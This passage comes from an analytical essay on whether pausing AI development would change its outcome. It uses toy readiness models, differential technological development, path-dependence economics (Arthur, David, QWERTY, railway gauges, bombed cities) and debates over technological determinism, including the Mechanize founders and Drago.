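Pearson acknowledges that he is speculating, but he thinks the war would almost certainly have taken a different form if the discovery had come even two years sooner. The war might have become nuclear earlier. Fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented it and let the Nazi regime survive, or might have hastened it as each side tried to destroy the other's nuclear installations.

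About six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bombs. If fission had been discovered two years earlier and the interval had stayed the same, the bombs would have been ready in the summer of 1943, while Germany was still fighting. But the interval would probably have changed, because the Anglo-American project to build a bomb began only in late 1941, well into the war, and governments at peace might have moved more slowly.

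The case supports the first three steps of the argument well, but it supports the claim of sensitivity less firmly. Uranium splits in the same way regardless of when people discover this, so an earlier discovery would probably have led to much the same weapons, though different countries might have had them.

Fission may also be an unusual case, remembered because of the war that followed. Segrè and Carlo Perrier discovered technetium, the real element 43, in 1937. If they had found it four years later, the world would have been at war, but it is hard to name anything of lasting importance outside science and medicine that would have gone differently. Conditions would have changed at least as much as they did for fission, but the outcome depended on them far less.

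### Readiness when AI arrives

A toy example with invented figures shows how a delay could change the outcome of the AI transition. Suppose a single number measures how ready society is for superintelligence, counting safety techniques, laws and institutions. Readiness is 40 today and rises by 5 a year, and the transition goes well only if readiness is at least 60 when superintelligence arrives.

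If superintelligence arrives in year 2, when readiness is 50, the transition goes badly. Pausing AI development for two years lets readiness rise to 60, and the transition to the same AI then goes well.

The outcome is sensitive to conditions only near the threshold. A one-year delay would raise readiness to 55, which is not enough to change the result. If the threshold were 45, the transition would go well without a delay. If it were 90, a two-year delay would not be enough, and eight years would be needed.

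The example also assumes that readiness rises as fast during a pause as before it. Bostrom's model of safety research progress gives a reason to doubt this. He expects only moderate progress until AGI exists, because researchers can study only its precursors and do not know which designs will matter. If they need new frontier models and readiness rises by only 1 a year during the pause, it will reach 52 after two years and 60 after ten.

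Readiness could also fall. Experienced researchers might leave, safety methods might fit only outdated models, and legislators might turn to other matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes some decay of this kind, with early safety lessons fading over time. If readiness fell by 2 a year, it would be 46 when AI arrived, lower than with no delay.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress much faster once researchers can study the finished system before its release. He expects it to advance very rapidly for a few weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, at roughly its earlier pace for several years, and then very slowly. If readiness started at 50 and rose at a rate of 20 points a year for the first three months and 10 points a year for the next nine, it would reach 60 in nine months. A short pause then could therefore raise readiness more than a long one earlier. These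 phases are a modelling assumption, though a reasonable one. A pause at that stage also means that somebody already holds a dangerous system, which others might steal or its owner might misuse.

Nobody knows the real threshold. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 80, each extra point of readiness within that range raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points.

| Readiness during a two-year pause | Readiness when AI arrives | Chance of success |
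|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50 | 25% |
| Rises by 5 a year | 60 | 50% |
| Rises by 1 a year | 52 | 30% |
| Falls by 2 a year | 46 | 15% |
| Rises as in Bostrom's phases, after AGI exists | 67.5 | 69% |

The threshold may also rise during the pause if unused computing power builds up and allows a sudden jump in capability afterwards. If the threshold rose from 60 to 65, a delay that brought readiness to 60 would no longer be enough.

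### Differential progress

A delay that gives readiness time to catch up is a case of differential progress, which means advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed a narrower version called differential technological development. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. In biotechnology, this means promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The order can matter even if all of these technologies eventually arrive.

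In the same paper Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to hasten. He wrote that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point "no matter what", and that superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology. But getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He was treating the danger from AI as roughly the same whenever it arrives. By 2026 he was using models in which the danger falls as safety research advances, so a delay can be worthwhile even for people who expect to face superintelligence eventually.

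Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but it might tempt the country that has one to strike first. A vaccine can serve as a weapon if its owners withhold it from an enemy. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective, and wonders whether the earlier view that it was protective merely reflected what people worried about in 2002. He recommends that varied and independent evaluators regularly reconsider such judgements. AI safety has the same difficulty, since a technique that makes an AI obey its owner reduces the risk of accidents but would also be useful to a dictator who owned one.

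Ord extends the idea beyond technology to moral and institutional progress. He argues that advancing some kinds of progress and not others could change how good the future is or how long it lasts.

Ord also points out the uncomfortable possibility that the argument supports delaying science and economic growth in general, as well as particular weapons. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would lower the value of the future by 1 unit, while advancing only moral and institutional progress would raise it by 3. If the effects simply add up, advancing the rest (science, technology and the economy) must lower it by 4. Ord does not claim that advancing all progress is in fact harmful.

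### Linked speeds

The main objection to differential progress is that different kinds of progress are linked, so slowing one may slow the others. Safety researchers need strong models to study, AI companies fund much safety research with the money their models attract, and legislators tend to act on problems they can already see. Safety work can also speed up AI development, since a method that makes an AI more reliable makes it easier to sell and so attracts more investment.

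In the toy example, suppose companies halve the speed of AI development instead of pausing, so that superintelligence takes four years to arrive rather than two. If readiness still rises by 5 a year, it will reach 60. If its growth also halves, to 2.5 a year, it will reach 50, the same as after two years at full speed, so the slowdown is a pure delay as far as readiness is concerned. If its growth falls by only a quarter, to 3.75 a year, readiness will reach 55.

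A slow-down therefore helps as long as readiness slows by a smaller proportion than AI does. Supporters of delay have good reasons to expect this. Training a safety researcher takes years however fast AI advances, and researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models. Several preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend don't require new models either. These include spreading data centres across democratic countries, drafting rules for property in space, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of AI in government.

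How long a useful pause must last depends partly on how much of the work needs frontier models, which is an empirical question. Suppose that readiness starts at 50 and normally rises by 5 a year, that half of this rise comes from work that needs new models, and that a complete pause stops that half. Readiness then rises by 2.5 a year, reaching 55 after two years and 60 after four. Extra funding for the other half could shorten the pause. If it doubled that half's output, readiness would reach 60 in two years.

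## Increasing returns and path dependence in technology

Increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, can make a passing difference permanent. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If noticeably more of them happen to keep left, the others have a strong reason to keep left too, and soon everybody does. A dog running into the road in the first few days could determine which side they settle on. Nobody could predict the result from what drivers wanted, and anyone who later explained it by the advantages of driving on the left would be mistaken.

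### An exact definition

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, the economic historian Paul David (2000) defines "path dependence" more strictly than people often do when they use it to mean only that history matters. His definition applies to stochastic processes, in which chance affects each step. Such a process is path dependent if its own history changes the probabilities of where it will be in the long run. If its long-run behavior is the same whatever happened earlier, the process is ergodic and therefore not path dependent.

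The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn process that illustrates path dependence. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Later draws change the odds much less. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, half of them red, drawing another red raises red's share by only about 0.05 percentage points.

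The share therefore settles down, but before the first draw, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. If the first draw is red, the chance that red ends up with more than half rises from 50 to 75 percent, and if the first three draws are red, it rises to 94 percent. If each draw instead added a ball of the opposite color, red's share would tend towards half whatever color came out first, and the process would be ergodic.

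Some things persist for a long time without being path dependent in this sense. A factory may keep running an obsolete machine because it has already paid for it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the subject, calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the machine wears out. By David's definition it would not count at all if the factory then bought the same new machine it would have bought anyway. By contrast, no track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use, but most of the world's railways still set their rails at a width that the engineer George Stephenson took from horse-drawn coal carts. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is already there.

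Path dependence also differs from chaos. Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt the importance of path dependence, link it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* to the mathematics of chaos, in which a tiny difference in starting conditions leads to very different results. David rejects the comparison. A chaotic system contains no chance, so two copies with exactly the same start would behave identically, whereas path-dependent histories can start identically and diverge because of what happens along the way. Chaos also need not change long-run averages. For example, a butterfly might change the date of a storm without changing how many storms a typical decade brings.

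David uses "lock-in" to mean that a process has entered a state it cannot leave without an outside shock. This can happen without path dependence. A marble rolling into a bowl with a single low point always ends up there, whatever its route. If the bowl has two hollows, small bumps on the way down can decide which one the marble ends up in, so the outcome is path dependent. The resulting state may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everyone regrets. Lock-in can also end. David's example is American telecommunications, where microwave transmission, new in the 1950s, undermined a regulatory system that eventually gave way with the breakup of the telephone company AT&T.

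### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of how increasing returns produce path dependence. In the model, people arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but they also care how many others have already chosen each one.

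Suppose A is worth 10 plus the number of earlier adopters of A to a person who likes A, and B is worth 8 plus the number of earlier adopters of B. For a person who likes B, the 10 and the 8 are swapped. At first, everyone follows their own taste. Now suppose four people have chosen A, one has chosen B, and the next arrival likes B. To this person, B is worth 10 + 1 = 11 and A is worth 8 + 4 = 12, so they choose A, which makes A still more attractive to whoever comes next.

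A lead of three is therefore enough to make everybody choose the leading technology from then on. With a lead of two, a person who prefers the other technology would benefit equally from both, and this example assumes that people then follow their own taste. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an explanation of the mathematics, gives the general rule that the lead must exceed the difference in taste divided by the gain from each extra adopter, which here is 2 divided by 1.

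Until one technology has that lead, A's lead over B rises by one when someone who likes A arrives and falls by one when someone who likes B arrives. This is a random walk, and it takes nine adoptions on average for either technology to get three ahead. In a quarter of cases it takes only three, because the first three people have the same taste. In about 6 percent it takes more than 21. The average is the square of the lead required, so weak returns delay lock-in a great deal. If each adopter added only 0.1 to the payoff, the required lead would be 21 and lock-in would take 441 adoptions on average.

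The order in which people arrive decides which technology wins. If three people who like A arrive before three who like B, all six choose A, and if the order is reversed, all six choose B. If the two types alternate, three people choose each, and neither technology has won yet.

Increasing returns are essential to this result, as the same example shows when the returns are constant or diminishing.

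| Returns | Payoff to a person who likes A | Largest lead | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 10 + users of A, or 8 + users of B | No limit | 0 or 100 percent |
| Constant | 10 from A, or 8 from B | Typically 10 after 100 adoptions, 100 after 10,000 | 50 percent |
| Diminishing | 10 − users of A, or 8 − users of B | 3 | 50 percent |

With constant returns, people always follow their own taste. The leader typically has 55 percent of the market after 100 adoptions, but only 50.5 percent after 10,000. With diminishing returns, once one technology leads by three adoptions, everyone chooses the other. In both cases, early accidents have no lasting effect on market shares.

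Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as the market grows. When A has six users and B has three, a subsidy of 1 unit is enough to make the next person who likes B choose it. After 100 more people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to be 101 units. Arthur warns that governments trying to keep two such technologies in balance are on a "razor-edge", because a small subsidy has no effect and a large one drives out the previously dominant technology.

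These results depend on returns that keep increasing. If the payoff in the example stopped growing after the second adopter of each technology, nobody would have a reason to go against their own taste, and A and B would share the market. Arthur recognizes that competing technologies can coexist when the gains from experience run out.

### Where increasing returns come from

Returns to adoption can increase for several reasons:

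- Learning. Engineers improve a technology as they gain experience with it. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once some were flying.
- Scale. The cost of each unit falls as output grows. A railway that carries more freight can carry each ton more cheaply, which draws customers away from the roads.
- Networks. A product is worth more to each user when others have it too. A railway company gains by choosing the same track width as its neighbors because trains can then run through.
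- Complementary investments. People buy equipment and learn skills that fit the technology, and these make it costly to change.

Expectations can strengthen any of these effects. If buyers believe that one system will become the standard, they choose it, and their choices make the belief true. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first.

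### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous case is the QWERTY keyboard, which *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) introduced to economics. In 1867 Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter whose typebars tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming, and in 1873 mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout.

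QWERTY's early lead was small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers soon offered machines that did not jam. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard called the Ideal, whose ten home-row letters could spell more than 70 percent of English words.

David thinks touch typing decided the contest. Its inventors adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY too. By then, better engineering had solved the jamming problem that was the original reason for the layout. The order of events mattered,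 because typists had learned QWERTY before that problem disappeared.

David also claimed that the industry had standardized "on the wrong system". August Dvorak and a colleague patented another layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys*. According to Puffert, they showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent. The Navy's finding was hardly independent, because Dvorak was its chief expert on time-and-motion studies when it ran the experiments.

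Puffert accepts that retraining typists would not pay, but says that Liebowitz and Margolis never tested David's explanation of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, without showing that any did so on a large scale. The size of the loss is still uncertain. Puffert reports ergonomics expert Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 percent less efficient than the alternatives. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) says that the layout was about as good a solution to a serious but temporary problem as its designers could have found in 1873. QWERTY is therefore better evidence that early events can determine a standard than that markets produce expensive mistakes.

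Laboratory evidence gives more support to the skeptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product, and found none. They concluded in 2009 that the danger of getting stuck this way was mostly in theorists' minds. This is a good reason to doubt that people commonly stay with a product they can see is worse, but it has less bearing on new technologies, because no experiment can reproduce decades of uncertainty about how good an undeveloped alternative might become.

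### Three degrees of path dependence

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided claims of path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, a better option was known and feasible, but people did not choose it.

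They illustrate the degrees with the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Sony's Betamax. If the two were equally good, VHS's victory would be first-degree path dependence. If Betamax had later proved better in ways that buyers could not have foreseen, the victory would be second-degree. It would be third-degree if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start but had not known that the others did too.

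Liebowitz and Margolis believe that only third-degree path dependence conflicts with standard economics, and that it is rare because somebody can usually profit by correcting the mistake. Another of Arthur's examples, in which everyone has the same payoffs, helps explain their argument. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3 for every ten. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if they had all chosen it. The outcome is inefficient but not path dependent, because it is the same whatever order people arrive in.

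If people knew these payoffs, nobody would want to be the first to adopt technology B, so its owner would have a reason to pay early adopters. Paying the first ten 6 units each and the next ten 3 each would cost 90 units. B would then match what A offered a first adopter and would soon pull ahead. The first hundred adopters would receive 1,750 units from B, compared with 1,450 from A, so the owner could recover the 90 units by raising the price later. Arthur's inefficient result therefore requires that nobody owns the better technology, or that nobody knows it is better. Both conditions are common for new inventions but much less common for mature products.

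The history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis on efficiency. VHS cassettes were larger and held more tape, which gave them a longer recording time that buyers cared about. When Betamax could record for two hours, VHS could record for four, and when Betamax reached five, VHS reached eight. But Puffert also describes research in which Michael Cusumano and colleagues (1992) found that suppliers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. This suggests that VHS won through both its longer recording time and increasing returns.

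David objects that the three degrees classify results by efficiency, when path dependence is a property of the process. He also thinks economists should count the cost of coping with past mistakes, such as the money companies spent repairing old software before the year 2000. Classifying by efficiency also leaves out who wins. If two companies could build equally good AI, a victory by either would be first-degree path dependence, supposedly the harmless kind. Yet which company won could matter enormously, because who holds power is part of the destination.

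### Reactors, railways and coal wagons

Haste may have affected the choice of technology in nuclear power. Most civilian reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan (1990), whose argument Puffert summarizes, traced their dominance to the Cold War. Engineers had already developed the design for submarines, and the American government cared more about demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear energy quickly than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then accumulated experience with light water, so it remained the sensible choice for new plants.

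Cowan thought that other reactor designs might have proved better with as much development, and gave scientific and engineering reasons. Nobody can check this directly, because no alternative has received as much. His evidence about why governments and companies chose light water is stronger than his evidence that they chose badly. In Liebowitz and Margolis's classification, this would probably be second-degree path dependence, since nobody in the 1950s knew how the alternatives would turn out.

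Railway gauges show the effect of a single early decision more clearly. When Stephenson won the contract for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, he used the width he already knew, 4 feet 8½ inches. His rivals had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert thinks if they had won, later railway gauges would have developed differently, perhaps very differently, because new lines nearly always copied the lines they joined. Many engineers would now prefer a wider track, but not strongly enough to justify the cost of conversion.

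The larger cost came from differences between regions. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, although its companies soon agreed on a common standard. Spain's track is still wider than France's, and Puffert gives an estimate of $5 billion for converting it. Forward-looking companies did remedy much of the early diversity of gauges, as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, and did so most easily where the incompatible networks were still small.

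Britain's coal wagons are Puffert's strongest example of inefficiency. Railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent, according to research by Peter Scott. Mines and other private owners held most of the small wagons, and the law required railways to carry them at fixed rates or pay heavy compensation. These rules had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century. Railways replaced the wagons only after the government nationalized both the railways and the mines. They might have done so decades earlier if the ownership rules had changed, so technical and institutional path dependence can reinforce each other.

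### Cities that lost their buildings or their purpose

Economists can also look for path dependence in cities. A city grows partly because its site is useful, for example as a harbor, and partly through increasing returns, because firms and workers gain from being near one another.

Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, studied the Allied bombing of 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War, which destroyed about 2.2 million buildings, almost half of the cities' total. The damage varied greatly from city to city, so they could compare each city's losses with its growth after the war. Most cities regained their place in the ranking of Japanese cities within about 15 years, and even Hiroshima had returned to its prewar growth trend by about 1975. If early accidents and increasing returns had determined which cities were large, some of the worst-hit cities should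 have fallen behind permanently. Davis and Weinstein concluded that the characteristics of locations largely determine where people live, while increasing returns affect how concentrated the population becomes.

Their study is strong evidence that a very large but temporary shock need not change the long-run outcome. It is weaker evidence against path dependence, since a city that has already locked in can also survive a shock. In the example with two technologies, if A has 103 users and B has three, A can lose half its users and everybody will still choose A. The bombs also left many landowners, street plans and survivors in place, so people had good reason to rebuild where they had lived before.

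Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that lost their original advantage. Boats travelling up rivers in the southeastern United States had to stop at the fall line, the first rapids inland from the ocean. Towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up where people carried goods around the rapids, a practice called portage. Some of the falls also powered early factories. Canals, railroads and other sources of power later made these advantages obsolete.

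Bleakley and Lin compared old portage sites with other places along the same rivers and along the fall line, and found that the portage sites were still more densely populated generations after portage stopped mattering. If the sites alone had kept the towns large, the towns should have lost their lead by then. Bleakley and Lin considered whether the lead came from old buildings and equipment that had not yet worn out, but their evidence pointed towards increasing returns. The main doubt is whether the sites had some other lasting advantage, which comparing them with nearby places makes less likely but cannot rule out.

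The Japanese cities lost their buildings but not the advantages of their sites, and they recovered. The American towns kept their buildings and held on even after their sites lost their advantage. Together, the studies suggest that a disruption does little to a well-established place, but that a temporary advantage at the time of settlement can have effects long after it has gone.

### What a delay can change

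These models do not include calendar time. Arthur noted that time itself might change the returns to adoption, but he left this out and made returns depend only on how many people had adopted each technology. The outcome would therefore be the same if everyone arrived ten years later in the same order. A delay changes the outcome only if it changes the order of adoption or the payoffs.

The order changes if the delay affects one option more than another. Suppose the first three people all like A, but a regulator keeps A off the market until they have bought something. They buy B, and its lead of three settles the contest. If the regulator had delayed both technologies equally, the same three people would have bought A later. The mix of people can also change during a delay. If new laws or new customers raised the share of arrivals who like B from 50 to 60 percent, A's chance of winning would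 fall from 50 to about 23 percent.

Payoffs change if somebody improves one of the technologies during the delay. If B became worth 1 unit more to everyone, it would need a lead of only two to win, while A would need a lead of four, and the chance that A wins would fall from one half to one third. An announcement might have a similar effect before any improvement is made, because buyers who expect A to come late may choose B to avoid being left with a system that nobody else uses.

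The same changes have much less effect after lock-in. If A already leads by ten, making B worth 1 unit more does nothing, because B would have to improve by at least 8 units to win back even the people who like it. A delay is therefore most likely to change which technology wins while the options are still close. This would apply to AI designs too if they have increasing returns.

A delay before lock-in can also give people time to find out which option is better. Puffert notes David's 1987 argument that lock-in may happen too quickly, before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. More time helps only if people use it to try the alternatives. A ten-year moratorium on civilian nuclear power in the 1950s might have let engineers compare several reactor designs. But if the Navy had kept building submarines during those years, the moratorium might have ended with light-water reactors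 further ahead than before.

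## Would the same AI be built anyway?

Using a pause to compare designs can affect the outcome only if more than one design could win. Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course of its own and that societies adapt to it. If determinists are right about AI, a delay would change when it arrives but have little effect on its design.

The best-known recent case for this view is *The future of AI is already written* (2025) by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way by banning some technologies and promoting others, but the water will eventually reach the valley floor. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They think the only real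 choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about.

### Why inventions might be bound to come

Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and people often call this web the tech tree. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree*, an article about mapping every major invention in history, draws a more surprising link between the movie camera and the revolver, which existed in the 1500s.

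Barnett and his co-founders argue that people discover this tree rather than design it. Their evidence is that inventions tend to follow quickly once their prerequisites exist, and that societies with no contact arrive at the same ones. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. The founders' modern example of an invention that followed quickly is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model had existed only since about 2020.

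Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, neglecting a line of research only postpones its results, because general progress eventually makes the neglected invention easy. The conjecture would be false if some such capability were physically possible but stayed out of reach however long people tried, or if people kept doing research and still never developed it.

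The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. Crossing an ocean by air in a few hours is a capability that several kinds of aircraft could provide. The conjecture also specifies no date, so it is compatible with a 50-year delay.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition makes people use the inventions open to them. A state that adopts a powerful technology becomes richer or stronger. Its rivals copy it or lose wars, trade and influence, so the states that remain important come to resemble one another without anyone planning it. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, so leaders do more to speed up adoption when states compete harder.

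Suppose one of two equally rich countries adopts AI and its economy grows by 10 percent a year, while the other abstains and grows by 2 percent. The first is about twice as rich as the second after ten years and more than six times as rich after 25. A country can therefore afford to abstain alone for a short time, but doing so for decades is very costly. If both countries abstain, neither falls behind.

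The most defensible version of determinism is that somebody will develop a capability if it brings large and quick advantages, has no good substitute, and is within reach of several competing groups. AI seems to meet all of these conditions. But competition rewards wealth and strength, so it gives no reason to choose between two designs that make a country equally wealthy and strong.

### What simultaneous invention proves

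Inventors working independently often make the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminum in 1886, without knowing of the other's work. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions with several independent inventors. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any one inventor, though nobody can know in advance what it will be.

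According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle made independently by more than one person, and that those made only once need a special explanation. The chemist Henry Cavendish, for instance, left many discoveries unknown at his death, and other people made them again. The proposal is hard to refute because Merton could say of any discovery made only once that others would have made it later, and this can seldom be checked.

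Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which scholars had hardly identified. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton warned that if funders supported fewer scientists, a discovery might become far from inevitable, at least for some time.

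A calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of scientists matters. Suppose each research team has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem in any year, independently of the others.

| Teams at work | Chance that somebody succeeds within a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 years |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 10% | 10 years |

Stopping half of 20 teams delays the discovery by only about five months, so one company's withdrawal from AI research would probably change little. Stopping 19 of them delays it by about nine years. The discovery still comes in both cases, so the calculation supports the determinists about the outcome, but it also shows that people have a good deal of control over the date. The calculation optimistically assumes that teams are independent, when real teams share ideas and often fail for the same reason.

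Simultaneous inventors also have much in common. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book on population by Thomas Malthus. Merton thought multiple discoveries proved that scientists far apart respond to much the same social and intellectual forces. Such discoveries are therefore better evidence of what different people would do at the same moment than of what people would do after a 20-year delay, when they would have read different books, used different tools and worked for different employers. The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish covers a much longer separation, but only at the level of farming, cities and states, which is too coarse to settle what kind of AI people would build.

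Simultaneous invention also does not determine who benefits. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on nearly identical telephones, and Bell got the patent. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937, two years before their countries went to war. Someone else would have built a jet engine if neither man had, but the balance of air power depended on what each government did with it.

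### Technologies that people left unused

Some societies had everything they needed for a useful technology and never used it. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, gives several examples in *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the Mechanize founders. The founders had listed the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations made independently. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than 60 miles long. Some historians blame a lack of suitable animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

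He also mentions a Greek mechanical calculator from the second century BC that nobody matched for about 1,500 years, and Roman concrete, which later builders did not know how to make for nearly two thousand years. These cases refute the claim that invention and use reliably follow once the prerequisites exist.

Determinists can respond that the better technology still won eventually. *Human agency at stake*, a reply that accepts that automation is inevitable, makes this argument about the submarine. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable one in 1620, but navies did not use submarines in combat for almost two centuries, because engineers had not yet solved problems such as propulsion and life support. On this view, circumstances determine how long societies diverge, but superior technology eventually makes them converge.

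Drago objects that nobody can refute a claim with no time limit. He adds that a technology that arrives from elsewhere is different from one a society would have invented itself. Carts, for example, reached Mexico because Spaniards brought them, and if every society had done without them, nobody would have known what was missing.

The historical cases have limited bearing on a delay to AI, because many involve societies that faced less competition or had less contact with others than countries do today. Companies in rival countries are already spending heavily on AI and watching each other closely, so AI is much less likely to go unused for centuries by accident, as the cart did among the Aztecs. Keeping it unused would take a deliberate and widely shared decision.

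### Deliberate restraint

The Mechanize founders think such decisions fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Their examples include the spread of printing despite Catholic censorship, the smuggling of British machine designs in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on encryption software, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. In each case the technology already existed, and authorities were trying to stop it from spreading. The examples show that copying is hard to prevent, and superintelligence may be just as hard to contain once it exists. They give less support to the claim that somebody will build it in the first place.

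Nuclear power and human cloning look like cases of successful restraint. The founders reply that coal, oil and gas could substitute for nuclear power, and that cloning would take decades to bring any competitive advantage, so one generation of abstaining proves little. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticized their essay online, and a commenter beneath his post replied that cloning could bring a great advantage by producing huge numbers of exceptional mathematicians, and that delaying superintelligence by one generation might be very useful. The founders' answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because cloned children take 20 years to grow up, while a company can profit from a new AI model within weeks. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that governments could restrain AI, but it shows that a feasible technology can go unused for decades.

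Another commenter gave the example of silk. China kept the technique for making it from spreading west for several centuries, even after the Silk Road opened, and apparently executed people who revealed it. The commenter conceded that controlling knowledge was a different task then. China was also using the technique itself, so the example is more relevant to who owns an invention than to whether people can do without it.

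Drago's more serious objection is that the founders' reasoning is circular. He thinks they judge how useful a technology was by when people developed it, so anything people gave up must not have been decisive, and anything decisive must have been developed. Determinists can avoid this circularity by stating in advance which technologies are decisive. The founders do so for AI, arguing that machines could in principle perform any task and so raise productivity almost everywhere. Their prediction about AI is therefore testable, even if their reading of history is not.

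His counterexamples often concern when a technology arrived or what form it took. Government subsidies made solar and wind power competitive with fossil fuels, but people would have had electricity without them. He also argues that people chose to hasten AI when Google published the design behind modern language models and wealthy donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and he thinks these decisions brought general AI decades closer. If he is right, the decisions are evidence that people can greatly change when AI arrives, which determinists can accept.

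The premise that restraint must fail is a prediction about politics. Kulveit criticizes the founders for ignoring the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together and so be able to choose its path through the tech tree. One commenter replied that this might take 100 or 500 years, while the problem will arrive in 10 to 50. That is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban is feasible. A delay of some years needs much less coordination, perhaps only an agreement between the few governments whose companies lead in AI, and the founders themselves accept that delay may be possible.

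### Chips, software and models

Capabilities might converge even if designs do not. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea sometimes wins because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, whether or not it is the best one. Her main example is the neural network, a program that learns from data by adjusting the strengths of its many connections. Researchers had most of the main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran the calculations too slowly, so researchers mostly turned to other approaches.

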